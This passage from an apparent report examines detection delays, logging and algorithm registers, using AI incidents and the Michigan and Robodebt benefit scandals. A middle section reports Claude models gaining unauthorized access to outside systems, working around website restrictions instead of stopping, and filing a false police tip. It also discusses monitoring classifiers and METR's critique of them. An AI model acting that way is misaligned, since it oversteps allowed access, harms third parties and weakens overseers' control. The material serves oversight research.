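| California SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
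| New York RAISE Act | Reports of critical safety incidents | 72 hours after learning of the incident | No. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These laws would not cover most of the failures in the benefit cases. The two state laws apply to AI developers, not benefits agencies or insurers. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the faulty Australian system would probably not have needed a log even under European law.

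The logging duty is also fairly loose. The Act requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies the contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. A benefits system's log could comply without including the reviewer's reason.

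Six months is a short time to keep logs, given how long errors can go unnoticed. If the Australian department had deleted records after six months, it would have lost the evidence for the first 11 months of cancellations by the time it learned of the problem. A sensible retention period is longer than the organization's longest detection delay so far, but the organization also has to weigh the privacy risk of storing personal data.

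The incident deadlines start at discovery, so they limit reporting delay but not detection delay. Suppose one company finds an incident after two days and reports it 16 days later, while another takes 200 days to find a similar incident and reports it the next day. The first company misses California's deadline and the second meets it, although the second left people exposed for 11 times as long. A company that monitors less will also find fewer incidents to report.

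The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but it sets no deadline for finding an incident. Regulators could fill this gap by asking in every report for the dates the incident occurred and was discovered. California already requires the date of the incident.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the news prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet.

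Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months. The company had measured its coverage against an incomplete list, and checking all 141,006 runs on that list could not reveal that others were missing.

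Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, but a version of Claude may share blind spots with the versions it was checking, and the first pass could have missed incidents without the signs it looked for.

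On 9 October Anthropic described a further group of unintended actions, which it considered much less severe. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude took these actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said that it had notified each agency involved and that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders cannot easily check its assessment of the impact, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, both to protect their systems and at their request.

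On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms that the police first heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable.

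Most of the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic telling the police seem to have passed before Anthropic discovered the error. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic took at most 19 days to tell the police once it knew. A legal deadline that started at discovery would not have covered the first 62 days or more. The tip probably didn't qualify as a critical safety incident under California law anyway, since that term mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

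The spam filter limited the error's impact long before Anthropic found the error, so the low impact is not evidence that Anthropic's own checks worked. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and began changing how it trains its models.

Whether to change the test setup, the model or both depends on the diagnosis. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which includes a letter from Anthropic to Congress about the earlier break-ins. The letter blamed the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals in the model, and Anthropic later walked it back. If the setup were the only cause, closing the connection would fully fix the problem. A model that works around restrictions would also need retraining, because it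 could do the same wherever it had access.

Anthropic has also tried to shorten detection delay. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, which watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut the delay in detecting those behaviours from months to seconds. But the classifier might not have stopped the police tip, because filling in a form on a website the model is allowed to visit is not one of those behaviours.

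Outside events led to several of these discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search, and preparing records for METR revealed the fourth incident. Australia's employment department learned of its fault by chance. The share of errors that an organization finds through its own routine checks is therefore worth tracking. If most discoveries come from outsiders or luck, other errors probably remain undetected.

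### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely. The report describes automated monitoring that examines records of internal use after the fact, and measures that block actions before they happen.

In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there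 had been one.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which makes their criticism of the monitoring more credible. That criticism is still a judgment about a document, and no measured catch rate supports it.

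If risk is low mainly because the model has limited capabilities, the risk can rise with the next model even if the monitoring stays the same. A manager who tracks only the number of incidents would see no change until something went wrong.

The August report also disclosed that one safety classifier had a gap that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of a category of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists another disclosure, that unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Neither gap proves that harm occurred, but the missing part of the classifier could not have raised an alarm during those eleven months, so the absence of alarms was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed.

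### Whether poor logs or long delays predict harm

No published study appears to have measured log coverage or detection delay in a group of organizations and then compared how much harm each went on to cause. Such a study would need to start with data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, and Chan and colleagues note that there is little of it.

When a fault keeps producing errors, longer delays in catching it cause more harm. Each extra month before the Australian department paused its system meant about 36 more unlawful cancellations, which is a good reason to shorten delays. But slow detection does little damage where errors are rare or easy to reverse, so an organization that is slow to detect errors today won't necessarily have a scandal later. The false police tip, for example, went unnoticed for months and apparently harmed nobody.

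The closest thing to evidence on logs comes from Wang and colleagues' study of failed AI agents. In 72% of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, so there was often time to step in. This suggests that a complete log is not enough unless a person or program reads it while the work is still going on.

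The study looked only at failures. If successful runs contained unused contrary evidence just as often, finding it in a log would not be a warning sign. A useful follow-up would apply the same method to successful runs and compare the rates. An AI model also did the annotation, with one instance reading each run, although the study checked some of its conclusions against existing human labels.

Besanson tested logging and control together in 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task. Software that checked strict limits before each action allowed no violations, as long as the checks were accurate. The simulation compared ways of enforcing rules, and its results support checking an action beforehand when it is hard to undo. It did not test whether real organizations with poor logs have worse outcomes.

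An agency with many local offices could test, at modest cost, whether low log coverage and long detection delays predict missed errors. It would measure both at each office in one quarter, then use blind second reviews to count the errors each office missed in the next. Offices with harder cases might have both worse logs and more errors, so the comparison would have to account for case type. Until someone does this, low coverage is best treated as a reason to distrust an organization's other figures, since a low error count means little when a third of the decisions cannot be reconstructed.

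## What public algorithm registers reveal

An organization can't check the logs of a system it has forgotten about. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed an incident because its list of runs was incomplete, and a government with hundreds of agencies has a much longer list to keep. Several governments now publish algorithm registers with an entry for each system.

The organization that uses a system writes its register entry, which describes the system and how people are meant to use it, not individual decisions. In the UK, the organization fills in a spreadsheet, the *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021), which has one summary sheet for the general public and eight detailed sheets for specialists such as journalists and researchers. It then emails the spreadsheet to a central team for publication.

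If an organization misunderstands its own software, its register entry will probably contain the same misunderstanding. An entry for Australia's automatic benefit cancellations would presumably have described them as lawful, because both agencies thought they were.

### Registers in four countries

The Dutch government once planned to legally require the registration of at least high-risk algorithms, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In September 2025, the responsible state secretary wrote that such a requirement was not appropriate for the time being (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Ministries had instead agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year, the cabinet told the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

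The UK's register is called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out the government policy requiring its use, which applies to government departments and to separately run public bodies that serve or deal directly with the public. They must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences public decisions or interacts directly with the public, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

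In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires most federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. In Canada, a government directive requires federal departments to answer a questionnaire about an automated decision system's possible effects before launching it, and to publish the result, called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Canada opened a separate federal AI register in November 2025.

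| Register | Duty to publish | Entries | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Agreement among ministries, no statute | 1,450 | June 2026 |
| UK | Government policy | 125 | April 2026 |
| United States | Statute | More than 1,700 | December 2024 |
| Canada | Directive for impact assessments | More than 400 in the AI register | November 2025 |

The British figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*. An undated page on the government's website, *Document type*, shows 155 records, so the register has probably grown since April.

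These totals can't show which government automates most. The Dutch register includes cities and provinces, while the British duty applies only to central government. The US inventories cover only AI, so even a complete one could leave out a rule-based benefits system. The Dutch register and the Canadian directive also cover rule-based software, which caused most of the documented failures.

Even within one country, the number of register entries depends heavily on which organizations have written them up. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that about 140 of 342 Dutch municipalities had published nothing by June 2026. The small municipality of Asten had 13 entries and the city of Maastricht had none, although Asten is unlikely to use more algorithms.

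### How much is missing

Finding out what a register leaves out requires comparing it with a separate list. The most useful comparison is the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The auditors asked 70 central government organizations to list their AI systems and, according to a Netherlands Court of Audit presentation (2024), interviewed 11 of them in depth. The organizations reported 433 systems, 5% of which were in the national register.

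The 5% figure is based on 433 systems, including 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organizations had stopped using, which leaves about 125 in regular use. The register contained roughly 22 of the 433, so even if all 22 were in regular use, fewer than one in five of the systems in use had an entry. The auditors' summary applies the 5% to all systems, although some senators later quoted it as a share of high-risk systems in questions published by the Eerste Kamer.

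The organizations had not weighed the risks of more than half of their systems against the benefits. They also did not know whether 35% of the systems in use were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) notes that they rated 30 systems as high-risk, but they rate their own systems and have a reason to choose a lower category because it brings fewer legal requirements.

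Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) gives an even lower estimate, that after two years about 2% of impactful algorithms had been published. The Dutch register uses "impactful" for algorithms that can significantly affect people but are not high-risk AI. Nobody had counted all of these algorithms, so the 2% depends on an estimate of how many exist.

In 2025 Dutch ministries sent their own progress figures to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer. The justice and asylum ministries sent a joint letter, and the finance ministry sent another on tax and customs.

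| Organization | Systems it said needed an entry | Dealt with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and asylum ministries | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Tax administration | 84 | 39 | 46% |
| Customs | 48 | 48 | 100% |

The justice and asylum ministries had published 11 of their 22 impactful algorithms but only 3 of their 10 high-risk systems, so the overall rate understates the gap where it matters most. The finance ministry expected the tax and customs entries in 2025 and the benefits office's entries in 2026, although the country's best-known algorithm scandal had involved childcare benefits.

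These percentages are much better than the auditors' 5%, but they aren't a follow-up to it, because they cover different organizations and include rule-based software. Each organization also measured itself against a list it had drawn up. The state secretary seems to have seen this weakness, having also asked the government's internal auditors, in the September 2025 letter, to test whether the register's entries were complete and of good quality.

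In March 2024, the National Audit Office reported that only 8 of 32 organizations said they always or usually complied with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the register then had seven records, according to Computer Weekly. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the slow progress, according to Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025). The register had grown to 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

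Even the count of records has been unreliable. One minister told Parliament in July 2025 that there were over 70, and another said in November that there were "over 36", according to Parallel Parliament. The second minister was presumably using an old figure.

By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. The commitment to publish these records left out tools that departments launched or discovered after March, as well as separately run public bodies, and the government identified the tools itself. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* therefore overstates the result when it calls it a "full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. An independent inventory like the Dutch one would be a better test of completeness.

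In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in their inventories. Fifteen of those 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some lacked required details, such as whether a system was already in operation, and some included uses that turned out not to be AI. This kind of audit can't reliably find systems that an agency never listed.

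Researchers can also check compliance from outside. Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* (2025) describes a search for statements from 224 agencies six months after the deadline. The researchers easily found 29, and a deeper search raised the total to 101, or about 45%. The rate may be higher among agencies required to publish, because the policy does not bind all 224. The full study, *AI transparency in practice*, concluded that the statements were harder to find than they should be.

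### What a few entries contain

The search page of the Dutch Algorithm Register gives a short summary of each system. The four systems below are all in use and come from listings changed on different dates.

| System | Category | Impact assessment | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking new healthcare providers for attention by the health inspectorate | Impactful | Data protection | 16 April 2026 |
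| Processing banks' reports of trades in Dutch government bonds | Impactful | "Field not filled in" | 24 November 2025 |
| Detecting green cover on farmland | Impactful | Data protection | 18 July 2025 |
| Measuring how concentrated a market is | Other | Data protection | 18 July 2025 |

None of these summaries includes error rates, override rates, numbers of appeals, incidents or staffing levels. The health inspectorate's entry does explain that new providers fill in a form and that a decision tree with fixed rules helps decide which providers the inspectorate should look at first. To judge whether this works, a reader would want to know how many providers the software ranks each month, how often inspectors disagree with it, and how many low-ranked providers later turn out to have serious problems.

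British records are longer. They cover decision-making processes, human oversight, technical specifications and risk assessments, according to the November 2025 answer in Parallel Parliament. A record may include test results for a model, but the oversight section mostly describes what should happen. A statement that an official reviews every recommendation doesn't show whether the official has six minutes or six seconds for each case.

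The numbers missing from the registers are the ones an outsider would need to spot overload. If an entry gave the number of decisions a month, the time a careful review takes and the reviewer hours available, anyone could calculate the office's utilization. Without the number of decisions, a system that handles ten cases a year looks the same as one that handles ten million. Publishing override and reversal rates would also help, provided the organization reported its results on planted errors too.

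Some organizations may be unable to supply these numbers. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the Dutch interior ministry's response to a study of software that selects cases for closer inspection, reports that the agencies interviewed do not keep or share the selections. The agencies said an official always examines the case before deciding. The ministry sees deletion as a safeguard because an old suspicion can't be used against someone later. But it also prevents auditors from checking later whom the software picked. The study was small, and the ministry warns against generalizing from it.

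### Indicators from a register

An organization could calculate four useful indicators from a good register and a few other records.

The most basic indicator is the share of known systems that have an entry. A low share is a warning that staff are running systems nobody has described, but the share can also fall because the organization has searched more thoroughly, while an organization that never searches can stay at 100%. Suppose an agency knows of 40 systems and has registered 36, or 90%. If a search then finds another 40, the share drops to 45%, even though the agency now understands its systems better.

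Something similar happened at the Dutch agency that supports businesses. It had published four algorithms when a task force identified 38. The agency then published nine of these, bringing its total to 13, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. The others did not necessarily need an entry, but a manager who had looked only at the original four would have badly underestimated how much the agency had automated.

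The safest way to calculate this share is to list the known systems using sources other than the register, such as software contracts, payment runs and automated letters. Even then, staff may disagree about what counts. The interior ministry notes that agencies may not recognize all their own case-selection tools, because ordinary selection is hard to distinguish from selection that builds a risk profile of a person.

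The delay between a system's launch and its register entry shows whether documentation keeps pace with deployment. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* calls for a record when an organization pilots or deploys a tool. Leaving out systems that still have no entry can make the average delay look too short. If an agency launched 20 systems a year ago and registered 12 of them after an average of four months, it would report a four-month delay by counting only those 12. Including the eight that have been waiting for 12 months raises the average to 7.2 months, and that figure will keep growing until the agency registers them.

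Clearing a backlog pushes the average the other way, so an agency that finally registers a ten-year-old system will appear to have become slower. Reporting new launches separately avoids this, but each entry must then include the launch date, not just the date of the last change.

The share of systems with a completed risk assessment is easy to check, but an organization can easily inflate it by reclassifying systems. Suppose an agency has 20 impactful systems and has assessed 12 of them, or 60%. If it moves five unassessed systems to the "other" category, the share rises to 80% without any new assessment. The Dutch register had 757 entries in that category in June 2026, compared with 653 impactful algorithms and 41 high-risk AI systems. There is no reason to assume that most of the 757 are misclassified, but an auditor should check a sample.

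The type of assessment also matters, because a data protection assessment may examine thoroughly who can see personal information without establishing how often the software is wrong. An empty assessment field, as in the bond-trading entry, may mean that nobody assessed the system, that it didn't need an assessment, or that somebody forgot to record one.

The age of the last update is the weakest of the four indicators when used alone. An old entry may describe a system that has not changed, while a recent update may only correct a spelling mistake. If HMRC staff had revised an entry a week before the unnoticed switch to five years of travel data, it would have looked current but been wrong. A better indicator is the number of entries last updated before the latest change to the software, its data or its rules, though counting them requires a reliable record of software versions.

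Growth in the total number of entries would be an unreliable fifth indicator of how fast a government is automating, because it can include systems that were already in use. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024) reports that the Dutch register grew from 109 entries in December 2022 to 291 in February 2024. The register then grew to 675 entries in January 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026. Over the same period, parliament pressed ministries to register systems they already had. The British increase in 2025 also came partly from a campaign to document existing tools.

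In the United States, real growth probably explains more of the increase. The 11 agencies that the GAO examined listed 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and their listed uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. But agencies were also following new reporting instructions in 2024, so some of the increase may come from changed definitions. Grouping systems by the date they went into use, instead of the date they were listed, would separate new deployments from late disclosures.

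The number of entries can also be smaller than the number of systems. The Dutch tax administration combined some of the 39 algorithms it had dealt with, leaving 35 entries. Combining algorithms may make the register clearer for readers, but a new algorithm could then be added to an existing entry without changing the total.

### Useful inventory or paperwork

Registers are useful because organizations seem to know little about their own systems. The task force at the Dutch business agency found most of its 38 algorithms because the agency had to register them. With a list, managers can check which systems lack a reviewer, a planted-error test or a usable log, and which use a data source that has turned out to be faulty. The Dutch regulator's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) calls registration the basis for transparency and oversight.

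Registers can help the public even though few people will read the entries. When the UK government developed its standard, people it consulted wanted specialists to be able to scrutinize the records on their behalf, according to the Open Government Partnership. A journalist who reads an entry about a faulty tool can help everyone it affects.

A register helps less with an individual appeal, because someone who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to search for it. The Dutch agencies in the interior ministry's study did not mention in their decisions that software had selected the case, although some were working on adding this.

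The argument that registers become paperwork is also persuasive. For its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the systems themselves. Six of the nine organizations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias, and the office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly. An organization could have written a neat register entry for any of these systems without discovering the problem.

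Targets can make this worse. The Dutch infrastructure ministry told each division to publish at least one of its impactful algorithms in 2025 and all of them by 2026, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. This is a sensible enough first step, but a division could meet the 2025 target by describing its simplest and least troublesome system.

Standard wording is another sign that a disclosure is mere paperwork. ANU Cybernetics' *Treasury*, part of an online tracker of Australian agencies' AI statements, marks template sentences and shows when an agency revised its text. Another ANU Cybernetics page marks a passage that three agencies share. Shared wording is harmless in describing a common policy but more worrying in describing how staff catch errors in a particular system, since two offices rarely have the same caseload, software and reviewers.

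Registration also takes staff time. The Dutch climate ministry, the Ministerie van KGG, pointed out that many agencies are short of technical staff and need the same people to modernize their software. If an agency has to choose between polishing entries for 50 minor tools and testing one system that stops benefits, it should test the system. A reasonable compromise would be a short entry for every tool and a detailed one for the few that can seriously harm people.

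No published study appears to show that organizations with better registers make fewer errors. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) compared the strengths, weaknesses, users and costs of registers in Chile, the EU and the UK. In March 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service evaluated how far its records improved public understanding and trust, but people can trust a system that is often wrong. Even if a study did find a link between better registers and fewer errors, the register might not be the cause, because a well-run agency is likely both to keep its entries up to date and to have enough reviewers.

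## Warning signs before three automated decision scandals

Without studies that test whether these indicators predict harm, the best evidence comes from known failures, where one can check which measurements changed beforehand and how early.

Three scandals left enough court files, audits and inquiry reports to trace the warning signs that preceded them. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that many welfare recipients did not owe. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed entire childcare benefits from families over minor errors. The first two systems applied fixed rules, while the Dutch authority also used machine learning to choose which applications to check.

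In the timelines below, the halt is the month when the practice that did most of the damage ended. A signal's lead time is how long before the halt it appeared.

### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared people's benefit claims with their employers' records and flagged any mismatch as possible fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* describes what happened next.

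MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If no answer arrived, it classified the person as having deliberately lied. Some multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even if the person had denied intending to mislead. According to a lawyer quoted by Bridge Magazine, one was "I needed the money", in reply to a question about why the person had felt entitled to benefits. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess.

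Many of the mismatches arose because MiDAS could take the quarterly wage total an employer reported and divide it evenly among the 13 weeks. It did this even when someone had truthfully reported weeks with no income, according to an earlier opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 in early 2014 before losing his job partway through the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $724 a week, so he appeared to have earned wages in weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

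The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo faced a $28,380 penalty on top of repaying $7,095 in benefits. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a payment demand, and the state could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages. The software also searched claims up to six years old, so it sent many questionnaires to people who had gone back to work and no longer checked their benefit accounts.

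CSG Government Solutions, the agency's consultant, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. This check would have been weak because an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead let MiDAS complete many cases alone, usually at night. Staff handled others, but they followed the same decision rules.

### The signals in Michigan

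| Event | Date | Distance from the halt |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS goes live | October 2013 | 22 months before |
| Agency staff tell an outside lawyer that the software is making bad decisions | 2014 | 8 to 19 months before |
| Fraud cases for the year reach three times the 2013 total | December 2014 | 8 months before |
| Appeal backlog peaks, and claimants sue in federal court | April 2015 | 4 months before |
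| Agency ends automatic fraud findings | August 2015 | Halt |
| State auditor reports on MiDAS | February 2016 | 6 months after |
| Agency finishes reviewing old cases | August 2017 | 24 months after |
| State court approves a $20 million settlement | January 2024 | 101 months after |

The first warning was available before launch. Bridge Magazine reports that the agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, about a year before it installed MiDAS. Fraud cases then rose from 10,535 in 2012 to 23,385 in 2014. Cases per employee therefore roughly tripled, much of which the agency could have predicted from its own plans.

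Fraud cases more than tripled between 2013 and 2014, but 2013 was a low year, with 7,164 cases. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) reports over 26,000 cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average, which implies a slightly different count and a lower baseline. The increase was large by any of these measures, and monthly figures would probably have shown it in the first half of 2014, more than a year before the halt.

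However, a rise in fraud findings after an agency adopts new fraud software can look like success to anyone who assumes the findings are correct. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

Hearings before administrative judges could have corrected that impression. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. They reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the other 92%, so that figure includes some undecided cases. The same mistakes recurred. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes a June 2015 hearing where a lawyer showed that the state had divided a woman's pay by 13 weeks, although she had started the job halfway through the quarter. Her employer confirmed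 the start date, and the judge threw out the fraud claim. Anyone who recorded the reasons for such reversals would soon have found the faulty rule.

The backlog of appeals is harder to interpret. It peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, but FOX 17 didn't report its level in June 2013, when the state auditor's graph begins, four months before MiDAS launched. The peak therefore shows how far behind the hearing office was, but not how much of the backlog MiDAS caused. Supporters of MiDAS had complained that the old software also produced a backlog.

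The backlog stood at 23,000 cases by July 2015, according to FOX 17's *Judge expresses frustration with unemployment agency, plus there's a 23,000 case backlog* (2015). The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* (2016) reports that in August the agency withdrew about 8,500 fraud cases from the hearing system to recheck them. That is about 37% of the July backlog, which gives a rough idea of how much of it concerned fraud. The other cases may also have involved MiDAS, since it also decided whether people qualified for benefits. Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of disputes that did not involve fraud.

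Unanswered questionnaires and returned letters would have been a better early signal than appeal figures, because the agency had both from the first month. MiDAS treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud, so any letter sent to an old address could lead to a fraud finding. Kristen Mendyk received three findings between November 2013 and January 2014, all sent to a house she had left. Another man learned of his only when deductions from his wages began, two years after the agency had written to the wrong address. People who didn't know about their findings couldn't appeal them, so they could not appear in the appeal figures in time to serve as a warning.

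### What Michigan's managers knew

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* does not establish when he gave this advice or which of two directors received it. It also records testimony that he and a colleague investigated whether the agency was labelling all overpayments as fraud and concluded that it was not. If his warning could be dated, it would give a better lead time than any in the table.

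Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, received updates on the MiDAS project every week or two, but she testified that she was unaware of any "issues" beyond the occasional hiccup. She ordered the automatic findings to stop around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. By then there had also been a lawsuit and several months of press coverage, so it is hard to say which of these persuaded her. In September she was still defending automatic decisions to the US Department of Labor, which ruled in November that they broke federal requirements.

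A federal appeals court later ruled in favour of both officials. Sutton (2023), writing for the court, found that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The decision settled whether the officials could be sued but left open whether better managers would have acted sooner.

Administrative judges were among the first to raise the alarm about Michigan's jobless agency, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* (2017). The newspaper obtained records showing that agency managers complained to a senior official of the hearing system, who put pressure on the most critical judges. One judge complained of being banned from hearing fraud cases. If an agency can influence who hears its cases, its reversal rate may fall only because the judges who ruled against it no longer hear them.

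The state auditor's reports came too late to count as warnings. The first appeared six months after the halt. The second, in April 2016, concerned two faults that had been in the design since 2013. It criticized the agency for gathering too little information before accusing people and for telling them too little about the accusations, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

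### The 93% error rate and the later reviews

The 93% error rate often attributed to Michigan comes from the agency's first review in 2016. Staff re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned 20,965, the Associated Press (2017) reported. MiDAS had decided all the reviewed cases automatically, so the 93% does not cover findings in which staff took part.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

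| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software flagged the case, then an investigator worked on it | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the 40,195 cases include the first batch of automatic cases, about 74% of the rest were reversed. In that case, the 93% figure overstates the error rate even for fully automatic findings, although the true rate was still very high.

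People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency said that most of them had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An earlier progress report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers the cases with some staff involvement. At that point, 72% of the reversals involved findings based on wages averaged over a quarter. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence.

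The 44% error rate is perhaps the most useful number for anyone designing a review process, because an investigator had worked on each of those cases. Investigators may have judged cases better than the software did, or they may simply have received stronger cases.

By comparison, appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the whole period. For each of those, about nine wrong findings had gone unchallenged.

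Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action took until January 2024 to reach a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Robodebt and income averaging

In its Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services treated average income as actual income. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, while the tax office held a total for the year. Robodebt divided the annual total by 26 and used the result as the person's income in each fortnight, unless the person could show otherwise.

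Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$1,200 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. They then lose the job, earn nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receive A$6,500 in benefits.

The annual income is 13 × A$1,200 = A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight. An income of A$600 would reduce the benefit by half of A$500, or A$250. The software would therefore calculate that the person had received A$250 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and would raise a debt of A$3,250 against someone who had reported everything accurately.

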